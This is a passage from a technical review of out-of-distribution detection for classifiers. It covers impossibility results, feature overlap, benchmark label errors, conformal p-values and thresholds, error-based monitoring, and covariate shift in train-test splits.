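Even if the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, an algorithm may not be able to learn to tell them apart. The ID distribution could consist of a million separate points on a line, with the OOD points in the gaps. After a hundred examples, a new value near an old one could be either ID or OOD. A perfect detector exists in each such domain, but Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ across all of them, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If 10% of inputs are OOD, that limit is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error from accepting everything. Their proof uses a set of classifiers with a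 VC dimension of only 1, so it also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

If the supports are more than $\tau$ apart, a simple detector works. It accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects the rest. No OOD input can be that close to an ID example, so the detector never accepts OOD data, and it rejects ID data less often as the training set grows. If the ID data form many distant clusters, the detector needs examples from nearly all of them, so no single sample size is enough for every domain.

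The user of this detector can measure how often it rejects held-out ID data and collect more examples until the rate is low enough. It therefore matters less that no fixed sample size is guaranteed to be enough. The main difficulty is the distance $\tau$, because the user can't tell from ID data how close the nearest OOD input will be.

For convex supports, the detector accepts everything inside the convex hull of the training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a distribution on a disc that puts nearly all its probability on the rim. The hull of any finite sample touches the rim only at the sampled points, so the detector rejects nearly all new ID data. Requiring the distribution to have a density rules out this example, but a distribution concentrated in a very thin ring is almost as bad. Real images show a similar problem, with only 1% of ImageNet test images falling inside the training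 hull when 30 features were used. Even a detector that eventually succeeds can still reject 99% of ID data after a million examples.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real distributions have helpful properties and nobody picks the worst possible domain. This explanation is plausible, but they leave testing it to future work.

### Overlap that the classifier creates

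A network's features for different classes can overlap even when the original images are easy to tell apart. Li and colleagues' network for airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those three classes but barely separated dogs from them. A plot of the two main directions in its feature space showed dogs almost entirely on top of cats. Li and colleagues argue that this overlap makes classifiers trained only on ID data the wrong tool for OOD detection.

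Li and colleagues measured how much information the features had lost by training an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features to tell them apart. They tested it on held-out examples and called one minus its AUROC the irreducible error. Across four ImageNet classifiers and three OOD datasets, even the oracle couldn't separate the two groups cleanly on the harder datasets.

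"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, and an earlier layer might keep information that the last layer drops. But a detector that never sees OOD data is unlikely to beat the oracle on the same features.

Ordinary detectors also did worse than the oracle, partly because they have no information about which features matter. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD inputs differ only by a shift of 3 in one of them. Distance from the centre gives an AUROC of about 0.97 when measured on that feature alone, but only about 0.67 when measured on all 100, because random variation in the other 99 hides the shift.

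Li and colleagues gave a detector based on Mahalanobis distance only the feature directions that worked best for a particular OOD dataset. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the vision transformers this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But nobody can choose the right directions without knowing the OOD distribution, because the best ones differ between datasets. The best directions for ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from categories outside the usual 1,000, made the detector considerably worse on photographs of textures and those from the nature collection iNaturalist.

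The two problems support the paper's conclusion to different degrees. Features that fail to distinguish dogs from cats result from training a classifier on too few categories. Uncertainty about which features matter would affect any detector that doesn't know the alternative distribution, including the density models that failed on house numbers.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), an audit by an independent researcher, reports a similar gap. Across 19 settings with seven datasets, a linear classifier given the OOD labels reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels closed the gap. The gap varied widely. For office memos the model had never seen, the labelled classifier scored 0.985 and Mahalanobis distance 0.937, so "not detectable" is an exaggeration there. The phrase fits much better for a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, where the labelled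 classifier scored 0.882 and the detectors 0.51 to 0.60.

The audit also found an overlap caused by the benchmark itself. An earlier version of the memo test counted memos as OOD, even though the model had trained on memos and the detector's ID examples included them. A detector based on how the model responds to small internal changes had an AUROC of 0.326 on this version. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Fixing the test removes this error, unlike the gap that Li and colleagues describe.

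### Uncertainty about the label

Many detectors treat an uncertain classification as a sign of OOD data. Li and colleagues object that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label is right, not whether the input came from another distribution. A photograph of a cat next to a dog may leave a cat-dog classifier uncertain even if such photographs were common in training. Conversely, a network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

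Many ImageNet pictures could reasonably have more than one label. When Li and colleagues tested how well uncertainty-based detectors separate these ID pictures from ImageNet-OOD, the detectors reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. In a broader test across 14 models, they set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of ID images. With the largest class probability as the score, an average of 66.5% of OOD images were also accepted as ID.

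They found the same problem in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they tested it on sentences from image captions, at least 95% of the OOD examples passed at the same threshold, which is no better than chance. This result is harder to interpret because the caption dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, so someone who wants correct answers might prefer the detector to let those sentences through.

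Separating the kinds of uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. *Epistemic* uncertainty, which many have hoped would reveal unfamiliar inputs, is uncertainty about the model's parameters. Researchers often estimate it by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. More ID data reduce this uncertainty, even if the data contain no information about OOD inputs. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as Li and colleagues added training data, and approached the performance of a model with no parameter uncertainty.

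### Larger models and examples of outliers

Detection improves slowly as models get larger and their training gets broader. Li and colleagues compared 12 models, up to a very large version of DINOv2 trained on images from the internet. Even with the largest model's features, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best ordinary detector performed considerably worse than the oracle.

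Another comparison covered 54 models, some of which were pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection that includes the source of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. Those pretrained on the larger collection scored much higher on detection than other models with similar accuracy. They had learned about the "OOD" categories in pretraining, so their scores are poor evidence that they can detect something new to them.

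Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give every label equal probability on examples from outside the known categories. Li and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using pictures from 597 other categories as the outliers. Detection improved on most of the OOD datasets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The classifier's accuracy also fell by over 10% on images with a covariate shift, such as blurred or noisy pictures of known objects.

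Adding an "other" category has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in that category, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Outlier examples therefore help most when users can already describe the OOD inputs they expect.

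### Shifts that a classifier cannot see

In *Semantic or Covariate?*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to identify in advance which new classes a classifier can't detect. Suppose a classifier has learned "dog", "daisy" and "school bus", and all the training dogs were collies, huskies and chihuahuas. Its training didn't require it to tell breeds apart, so it may not distinguish a beagle from the dogs it was trained on. If it had learned each breed as a separate class, it might well detect that the beagle was new.

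They make this precise for a simplified case. The inputs of each class $i$ follow a bell curve $N(\mu_i, I)$ around its own centre, and a linear classifier can separate the classes. The *semantic space* $S$ consists of all directions that one can build from differences between class centres:

$$S = \text{span}(\{\mu_1-\mu_2, \dots, \mu_k-\mu_{k-1}\}).$$

The remaining directions form the *covariate space*. The theorem also assumes that the average predicted probability of every class stays at $1/k$ throughout training, and that the covariance between a class's probability and an input feature never has the opposite sign to the feature's weight. Under these assumptions, the trained classifier's outputs do not depend on the covariate space. If an OOD class has the same semantic component as a known class, the classifier's outputs for the two have identical distributions, so no method that uses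 only these outputs can tell them apart.

For example, let cats be centred at (−1, 0) and dogs at (1, 0), where the second coordinate measures coat length and the semantic space is the horizontal direction. A new species at (1, 4) is four standard deviations from dogs in coat length, so the distributions barely overlap and a detector that uses coat length directly would have an AUROC of 0.998. A detector that uses the classifier's output would have an AUROC of 0.5, because the classifier discards coat length.

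Long and colleagues propose to restrict tests to "Tractable OOD", where the centre $\mu_o$ of the OOD class differs from every known class within the semantic space:

$$\lVert s_o - s_i \rVert_2^2 \ge \delta \quad \text{for every known class } i,$$

where $s_o$ and $s_i$ are the semantic components of the two centres. They tried three detectors on artificial data with four classes in four dimensions. Without a semantic shift, the AUROCs were between 0.506 and 0.518, however the other two dimensions changed. With one, they were between 0.734 and 0.797. With a quarter of that shift, they were only about 0.58 to 0.59, so "tractable" means that detection is possible, not that it is easy.

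The restriction is fair for comparing output-based detectors, because a test that none of them can pass reveals little about which is best. But it would be dangerous as a safety standard, because a hospital still needs to catch an unknown disease that differs from the known ones only in ways the classifier ignores. The theorem doesn't rule out catching it, since a detector could use the original scan. In Long and colleagues' artificial test, the inputs themselves served as the features, so they excluded methods that work directly on features to avoid "cheating". A hospital would want a detector to use the inputs in this way.

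### Abstaining without deciding what is OOD

A shelter may not need to know whether an animal came from another distribution. It may be enough for the model to answer when it can and abstain otherwise. In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed *PQ-learning*, named after a training distribution $P$ and a test distribution $Q$, as a way to do this with guarantees for any $Q$. The learner receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled examples from $Q$. With high probability, it must return a classifier for which

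$$\Pr_{x \sim P}(\text{abstains}) + \Pr_{x \sim Q}(\text{answers wrongly}) \le \epsilon.$$

The first term prevents the classifier from abstaining on everything. There is no direct limit on how often it abstains on $Q$, because $Q$ might be entirely unfamiliar. But the probability of abstaining can differ between $P$ and $Q$ by at most $TV(P,Q)$, so the classifier can abstain on at most $\epsilon + TV(P,Q)$ of the test data. For the two intervals, this limit is 60% plus $\epsilon$.

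The learner may also answer outside the training support. Suppose it knows that a single cut-off weight separates cats from dogs, and every training animal between 5 and 10 kg was a dog. A 14 kg animal is outside the training support, but the learner can still call it a dog because every cut-off that fits the training data gives that answer. If the learner also has to consider rules under which dogs have an unknown maximum weight, some rules that fit the data classify the animal as a dog and others don't, so the learner should abstain.

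Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022), in *p-DkNN*, apply abstention to trained neural networks. Their method measures an input's distance to nearby validation examples of each class in every layer, and tests statistically whether one class is significantly closer. It abstains if the evidence is too weak or the input lies too far from the convex hull of the predicted class. They report a proof that the method is a PQ-learner.

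Fang and colleagues point out that PQ-learning needs test data during training and that its guarantees assume realizability. A shelter that must decide about each animal on arrival doesn't have next month's animals to train on. Realizability means that one of the rules the learner considers gives the right answer for every input, so the guarantee for "any test distribution" doesn't cover a fox if the only possible answers are "cat" and "dog". The shelter could add rules that answer "neither", but without training examples to show where that category begins, the model would have to abstain more often.

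## Drawing a boundary through gradual change

Some new data differs from the training data in kind, as a fox differs from a cat, but many differences are a matter of degree. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, for example, researchers tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They brightened the test images by a factor of 2, 3 or 4 and measured how many the classifier still got right.

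| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

The unaltered images are ID by convention, and many people would call the images at factor 4 OOD. The table doesn't show where between them images become OOD. If any difference in distribution counts, the boundary lies just above factor 1. If images become OOD once accuracy drops below 80%, it lies just above 2. With a threshold of 50%, it lies at about 3.3, assuming accuracy falls linearly between 3 and 4. Accuracy falls fastest between 2 and 3, but another network's accuracy might fall fastest elsewhere. Even at factor 4, this network does far better than the 10% expected from guessing.

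Pixel values don't determine when a brightened image becomes out-of-distribution. Doubling the pixel values of a dark photograph with an average of 60 raises the average to 120 (if no pixel reaches the maximum of 255), close to the average for CIFAR-10 as a whole. The brightened picture is then more typical in brightness than the original. Labels don't determine the boundary either, because enough brightening turns a picture of a dog into a white square, and people would disagree about when it stops being a picture of a dog.

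The same paper mentions an unambiguous definition, under which a *set* of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a limit the user has chosen. This could help a hospital notice that its model is getting worse from month to month, but it doesn't determine whether a single image is OOD. The classifier still recognizes one of the cats at factor 4 and misclassifies one of the frogs at factor 1.

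### Grading the shift

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem of drawing a boundary through gradual change to the sorites paradox. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. Similarly, raising the brightness factor by 0.001 never seems to make an ID image OOD, but 3,000 such steps raise the factor from 1 to 4. The paper proposes measuring how far an image has shifted instead of debating whether it is still ID.

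Their benchmark, IS-OOD (for "incremental shift"), grades about 11.6 million images from a large version of ImageNet by their distance from the usual 1,000 categories. It grades semantic shift and covariate shift separately, in four steps:

- The researchers wrote short texts that each combine an object with a style, and used CLIP to turn the texts into features.
- They trained a rotation of the feature space after which half of the coordinates respond mainly to the object and the other half mainly to the style.
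- They applied the same rotation to the images, which is possible because CLIP places images and texts in a shared feature space.
- They measured how far each image lies from the ordinary ImageNet images in each half, and divided both distances into eight levels.

The semantic shift of an image $x$ is

$$D_{sem}(x) = \min_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} \text{dist}(x_{sem}, z_{sem}),$$

where $x_{sem}$ is the object half of its features. In practice they used the tenth-nearest image, to reduce noise. The separation is good but incomplete. CLIP classified 67.5% of ImageNet test images correctly from the object half alone, compared with 70.1% from all the features. From the style half it still got 7.3% right, when guessing would give 0.1%.

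Long and colleagues then tested eight detectors on a network trained on ImageNet, using one group of images at a time as the OOD data. For most detectors, the AUROC rose by nearly 40% from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. Each semantic level added about 5.6 points to the AUROC when the score was the largest class probability. Two detectors, GradNorm and RankFeat, gained only about one point per level, so they may be responding to something other than meaning.

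Covariate shift had a smaller effect, and whether it helped or hurt depended on how large the shift was. On the real images, a larger covariate shift made seven of the eight detectors slightly worse at recognizing OOD objects. On images generated in 51 styles, some as extreme as paper cut-outs, five of the eight detectors did better as the style became stranger. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change of style makes the object harder to recognize, while an extreme change itself looks OOD.

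Grading clearly helps people understand a detector, but it doesn't remove the boundary. To compute an AUROC, the researchers had to count every image in a group as OOD, even at the lowest level of semantic shift. Yet they criticize benchmarks that count an "African bush elephant" as OOD for a model whose classes include "African elephant". A low AUROC on such images may mean that the detector is working properly. The grades also depend on CLIP, which the researchers call a "referee", though they acknowledge that its text and image features don't align perfectly. A shelter or hospital still has to choose the level of shift that triggers an alarm.

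### Near and far

A coarser scale has two grades, near-OOD for data that resemble the ID data and far-OOD for data that don't. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues assign these grades by meaning for the CIFAR datasets. CIFAR-100 is near-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier because both show specific objects, while digits, textures and scenes are far-OOD. For ImageNet, they assign the grades by detector performance instead, and the datasets that are harder to detect count as near-OOD. The table shows the AUROC of the largest class probability used as the detection score.

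| Reference | Basis of the grades | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Meaning | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | Meaning | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet | Difficulty for detectors | 0.760 | 0.852 |

When CIFAR-100 was the reference, near-OOD data were easier to detect than far-OOD data. This finding was possible only because the near and far grades didn't depend on the detectors' performance. For ImageNet, the grades were based on that performance, so near-OOD data are harder to detect by construction. A new detector that does well on a near-OOD dataset could move the dataset into the far-OOD group, even though its images hadn't changed.

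Images very different from the training data can also be hard for a particular detector. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested ImageNet detectors on simple artificial images. With one type of network, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance accepted every all-white image as ID. The brightness series ends in an all-white image, and a faulty camera might well produce one.

Detectors may also succeed on far-OOD data for the wrong reason. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that existing methods rely heavily on covariate shift, although they are meant to detect semantic shift. They work when the OOD images look different in every way, but they tend to reject known objects in an unfamiliar style. Long and colleagues found that meaning mattered more than style. The two results are compatible because the real images in IS-OOD all come from one large collection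 and vary rather little in style.

### Known objects in the OOD test sets

A dataset can also be difficult because some of its "OOD" images aren't OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet. They counted an image as ID if it showed any object from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

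| Dataset | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from similar category names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others are incidental, as when a picture in the category "striped" shows a zebra.

Such errors limit the score that even an excellent detector can reach. Suppose a detector scores every truly OOD image above every ID image, and treats the mislabelled images like other ID images. Its AUROC would be $0.584 \times 1 + 0.416 \times 0.5$, or 0.79, on SSB-hard and 0.70 on Places. SSB-hard is also one of the two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, so known objects probably account for part of the difficulty of that near-OOD benchmark. They can't account for all of it, because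 Bitterwolf and colleagues built the other dataset, NINCO, to contain no known objects.

The errors penalize good models in particular. In one picture of a flying fox, a kind of bat, a strong network recognized the oranges behind the animal. Oranges are a known category, but the benchmark counted the network's confidence as a mistake. A weaker network took the picture for a squirrel monkey, and the benchmark counted its low confidence as a success. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled images from Species and set each detector to accept 95% of ID images. The share of OOD images accepted fell by 25.6 percentage points for the largest class probability and by 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance, so the mislabelled images had also hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

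The CIFAR benchmarks needed similar repairs. Besides the 1,305 scene photographs, Zhang and colleagues left out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet.

Human checking helps, but it doesn't catch every known object. OpenImage-O contains only images that two independent annotators had both labelled OOD, yet nearly 5% of the sample still showed a known object. For NINCO, the researchers inspected every image and read up on the difficult categories. They decided that a northern elephant seal is not a "sea lion", partly because it has no external ears. They left out Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet category lists both "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean species. They also dropped any image if they couldn't tell whether it contained a known object.

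NINCO kept 5,879 images in 64 categories, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes it as a reliable benchmark. But dropping the doubtful images removes the cases near the boundary without showing where the boundary is. A good score on NINCO is therefore weak evidence of how a detector behaves on doubtful images, which a deployed system can't drop.

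Human difficulty is also not a good guide to machine difficulty. The best detector overall accepted 84% of the doughnuts in NINCO as ID, usually because the network classified them as bagels. It also accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which many people would confuse with sea lions. A network trained on more categories identified 92% of those seals as fur seals, so the pictures contained enough information to identify them.

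### Fixing the rate of false alarms

A detector's score usually changes gradually, so someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. The most common choice is a threshold that accepts 95% of held-out ID data. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5% and requires no OOD data, but it does not determine how many OOD inputs the detector will catch.

Papers often report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive. Bitterwolf and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so their rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it flags 95% of OOD inputs. If ID scores follow $N(0,1)$ and OOD scores follow $N(3,2^2)$, the same detector has a rate of 25% by the first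 definition and 61% by the second.

With a small held-out sample, the 5% itself is uncertain. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that takes the sample size into account. The user trains any score $s$ on some of the ID data, with low values for suspicious inputs, and computes it for $n$ other ID examples, called the calibration data. The p-value of a new input $x$ is

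$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose a hospital has 999 calibration scans, and 19 of them score as at least as suspicious as a new scan. The p-value is 20/1000, or 2%. If the new scan comes from the same distribution as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so the probability of a p-value of 2% or less is 2%. This holds for any distribution, even if the suspicion score is poor. Raising an alarm when $p \le 0.05$ therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

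The guarantee requires the calibration data and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with i.i.d. draws. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, gives exchangeability as the condition for this kind of p-value. It also mentions extensions to covariate shift, which would suit a hospital that doesn't want an alarm merely because its patients are getting older.

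The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. Bates and colleagues note that the actual false alarm rate at level $\alpha$ varies from sample to sample, following a Beta$(\ell,\, n+1-\ell)$ distribution, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 100 calibration scans and a target of 10%, about one hospital in 18 would have a false alarm rate above 15%. The researchers offer a correction that holds for most calibration samples, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration scans, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the hospital will miss somewhat more OOD scans.

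Conformal p-values don't make a poor score more useful. If a network's features can't distinguish dogs from cats, dogs will get the same p-values as cats, and a threshold of 5% will flag about 5% of the dogs. The p-values also don't locate a natural boundary in the brightness series. If the average score falls steadily as images get brighter, the p-values will too, and 5% is a convention that the user could replace with 1%.

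### When OOD inputs are rare

A false alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but most alarms can still be wrong. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and the detector catches 95% of them. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and 95 of those trigger an alarm. Of the 9,900 ID inputs, 5% also trigger one, which makes 495 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 16\%.$$

If 10% of inputs were OOD, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The AUROC would be identical in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are.

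Someone with a batch of inputs can instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs from smallest to largest, finds the last position $k$ at which the p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the first $k$ inputs. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the expected share at most $\alpha$ for conformal p-values, even though the p-values all depend on the same calibration data. This guarantee, too, is an average over calibration samples.

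The procedure is strict when OOD inputs are rare, so it misses more of them. To flag 100 of 10,000 inputs with $\alpha = 0.1$, it requires p-values of at most 0.001, which are impossible with fewer than 999 calibration examples. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the scores of ID and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for the detector to catch 95% of OOD inputs at a false alarm rate of 5%. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 85% of the inputs it flags are OOD, but it catches only 58 of the 100 OOD inputs instead of 95.

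Which setting is better depends on the costs. If a missed OOD input costs as much as 10 false alarms, the strict setting is cheaper, with a total cost of about 431 false alarms per 10,000 inputs compared with 545. If a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, the loose setting is much cheaper, at 995 compared with about 4,220. Someone who knew both densities could put the costs directly into the threshold. With a share $\pi$ of OOD inputs, they should raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds

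$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

Expected losses also give the brightness series a boundary. Suppose a person can label any image correctly, with a loss of 1 for each image they label. The expected loss from letting the classifier answer is its error rate times the loss from a wrong answer. The person should take over when this product exceeds 1.

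| Brightness factor | Error rate | A wrong answer costs 2 | A wrong answer costs 4 | A wrong answer costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 19.6% | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 44.8% | 0.90 | 1.79 | 4.48 |
| 4 | 62.1% | 1.24 | 2.48 | 6.21 |

With the same images and the same classifier, someone sorting holiday pictures might let the classifier handle factor 3, while someone for whom a mistake is ten times as bad as a check should stop it before factor 2. The calculation uses the model's error rate and doesn't require deciding whether an image is OOD.

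### Asking whether the model errs

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* avoids the boundary between ID and OOD by judging a monitor on how well it separates inputs the model gets right (the model's scope) from those it gets wrong. The paper calls this out-of-model-scope detection, and describes OOD detection as a proxy for it that researchers adopted because models tend to fail far from their training data.

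To test the stand-in, the researchers used three reference datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new categories, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network fail. With two network architectures, this made 54 scenarios. The researchers then simulated a *perfect* OOD detector from the known ID and OOD labels and counted how many of the model's errors it would catch.

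Even for new categories, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios, because the models also made mistakes on in-distribution images. It did worse on the altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct answers. For instance, rejecting every CIFAR-10 image at brightness factor 3 discards the 55.2% that the classifier gets right.

The 7% figure probably understates the problem for a deployed system, where OOD inputs may be rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs show unknown categories and the other 9,900 are ID, an error rate of 6.3% on the ID images produces about 624 errors. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the 100 errors on unknown categories, or 14% of all errors.

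The researchers also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on the task. A method that draws boxes around the training features caught the largest share of the model's errors, but it didn't stand out as much at catching OOD inputs. A team that picked its monitor by OOD scores could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors. The box-based method caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, when the researchers fitted it without the training images that the model had misclassified.

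In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) reached nearly the same definition by addressing a disagreement about covariate shift. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some studies count all covariate-shifted images of known objects as ID, while others count them all as OOD. Averly and Chao instead accept such an image if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. By this rule, the first convention is right only if the classifier recognizes every such image, and the second only if it recognizes none. They set the threshold so that 95% of *correctly classified* ID images pass. Misclassified ID images usually have lower scores, so leaving them out allows a stricter threshold, which rejects more images of unknown categories.

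In Averly and Chao's experiments, no detector was best for every kind of error, and the best choice also depended on the classifier. The largest class probability, the oldest and simplest score, often did better than newer methods at finding misclassified images of known categories. The covariate-shifted images that a classifier got wrong were easier to detect when the classifier was more robust. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* objects that the definition exposes problems with existing detectors without solving them. The objection is fair, since Averly and Chao set out to test existing scores, not to invent a new one.

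A more serious objection is that the definition needs the true label, which nobody has for a new input. Labels can also bring back the problem the definition was supposed to avoid, because someone must decide whether a nearly white picture still shows a dog before they can say whether the classifier is wrong about it.

The definition also makes the test depend on the model. If one classifier makes 600 errors on a test set and another makes 300, their monitors have to detect different sets of images, and the second classifier's 300 may be the hardest ones. A monitor's score can therefore fall because the model improved, so comparisons between monitors are clearest when they all use the same model.

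Labeling a classifier's answer "wrong" doesn't explain the error. An error on an unaltered frog calls for a better model, one on a washed-out truck calls for a different camera setting, and one on an animal the classifier has never learned calls for a new category. Correct answers can also be luck. A model that guesses at random among ten labels is right about 10% of the time, and those inputs count as within its scope although it has learned nothing about them.

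*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) treats detecting new classes and detecting failures as separate goals, and later work hasn't settled on one of them. Li and colleagues (2025) still hold that the right question is whether an input comes from a different distribution. A hospital that mainly wants fewer wrong diagnoses is better served by detecting the model's errors. A biologist looking for undescribed spiders needs a detector for new classes, because a monitor that only predicts errors would flag a new species and a blurred photograph of a common one in the same way.

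## Checking a train-test split for covariate shift

An error rate depends on the test set, which developers usually get by splitting one dataset in two. If the cases are independent draws, a random split gives both parts the same underlying distribution, but the cases in the two parts may still look different. Many people nonetheless assume that a random split, or one that gives both parts the same share of each class, rules out covariate shift.

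Suppose the shelter has records of 100 animals, all independent draws from one distribution, and picks 20 at random for testing. The 20 test animals may well be heavier on average than the other 80. In units where weight has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{80} + \tfrac{1}{20}} = 0.25.$$

With 50 independent features, the largest gap is typically about 0.6. Testing each feature separately at the 5% significance level will find "covariate shift" in $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%, of random splits. With a hundred times as many animals, the gaps would be ten times smaller, but the 92% would stay the same because a significance test adjusts to the sample size. Requiring a p-value below 0.001 for each feature reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 5%.

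In *Beyond Random Partitioning*, Liu, Ottesen and colleagues (2026) randomly split 149 patients with brain scans into groups of 105 for training, 22 for validation (tuning the model) and 22 for testing. The average peak brightness was 1.40 in the training group and 34% higher, at 1.88, in each of the other two. Peak brightness had a standard deviation of about 0.8 across patients, so a gap this large between the training patients and the other 44 should occur in only roughly one random split in a thousand. The average for a test group of 22 would typically differ from the average of all 149 patients by about 0.16, or 10%.

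To prevent such splits, Liu and colleagues described each patient by six numbers, such as peak brightness and length of follow-up, sorted the patients into four clusters, and divided each cluster in the same proportions. The three averages then differed by only about 2%. The researchers didn't show that this makes a model's test score more accurate, and they say that any benefit will depend on the dataset.

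### What stratifying does

A stratified split equalizes the class shares. If 40 of the 100 animals are cats, 32 go into training and eight into testing, but the cats in each set are still chosen at random. If species explains 30% of the variance in weight, stratifying reduces the standard deviation of the gap from 0.25 to $0.25\sqrt{0.7}$, or 0.21. For a feature unrelated to species, stratifying makes no difference.

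Equal class shares in the training and test sets are still worth having. Suppose a dataset of 40 cats and 60 dogs is used for leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the model on each animal after training it on all the others. The training set has 39 cats when the held-out animal is a cat and 40 when it is a dog. A rule that ignores the animal and gives a higher cat score when the training set has 39 cats would have an AUROC of 1. Every animal in the test set is missing from the training set, so an excess of one class in the test set leaves a shortage of it in the training set.

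### Folds that balance the inputs

In $k$-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into $k$ parts, called folds. Each fold serves once as the test set for a model trained on the others, and the developer averages the results. Moreno-Torres, Sáez and Herrera (2012), in *Study on the Impact of Partition-Induced Dataset Shift on k-fold Cross-Validation*, compared four ways of making the folds, all of which keep the class shares equal:

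- Standard stratified folds distribute the examples of each class at random.
- Distribution-balanced folds (DB-SCV) start with a random example and keep moving to the nearest unused example of the same class, placing each one in the next fold in turn.
- Optimally balanced folds (DOB-SCV), which the researchers introduced, use small groups of neighbours instead of one long chain.
- Maximally shifted folds (MS-SCV) follow a chain like DB-SCV's but fill one fold completely before starting the next.

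DOB-SCV handles one class at a time:

1. Pick a random example that isn't in a fold yet.
2. Find its $k-1$ nearest unused neighbours of the same class.
3. Put each of these $k$ examples in a different fold.
4. Repeat until the class has no examples left.

Suppose six cats weighing 3.0, 3.1, 4.0, 4.2, 5.0 and 5.1 kg are split into two folds of three. Whichever cat DOB-SCV starts with, it separates 3.0 from 3.1, 4.0 from 4.2 and 5.0 from 5.1, so each fold gets a light, a medium and a heavy cat. A random split would put the three lightest cats in the same fold one time in ten.

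The study used 27 two-class datasets and compared nine classifiers in pairs. The researchers treated each classifier's average over 200 extra runs with standard folds as its true performance. They kept the pairs whose true performance differed across datasets with a p-value of at most 0.1. For each type of fold, they then ran 100 single experiments and counted how many found the difference significant, using the p-value from the true comparison as the threshold.

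| Type of fold | 2 folds, five times | 5 folds, twice | 10 folds, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOB-SCV | 52.7% | 55.7% | 49.9% |
| DB-SCV | 51.3% | 52.7% | 51.1% |
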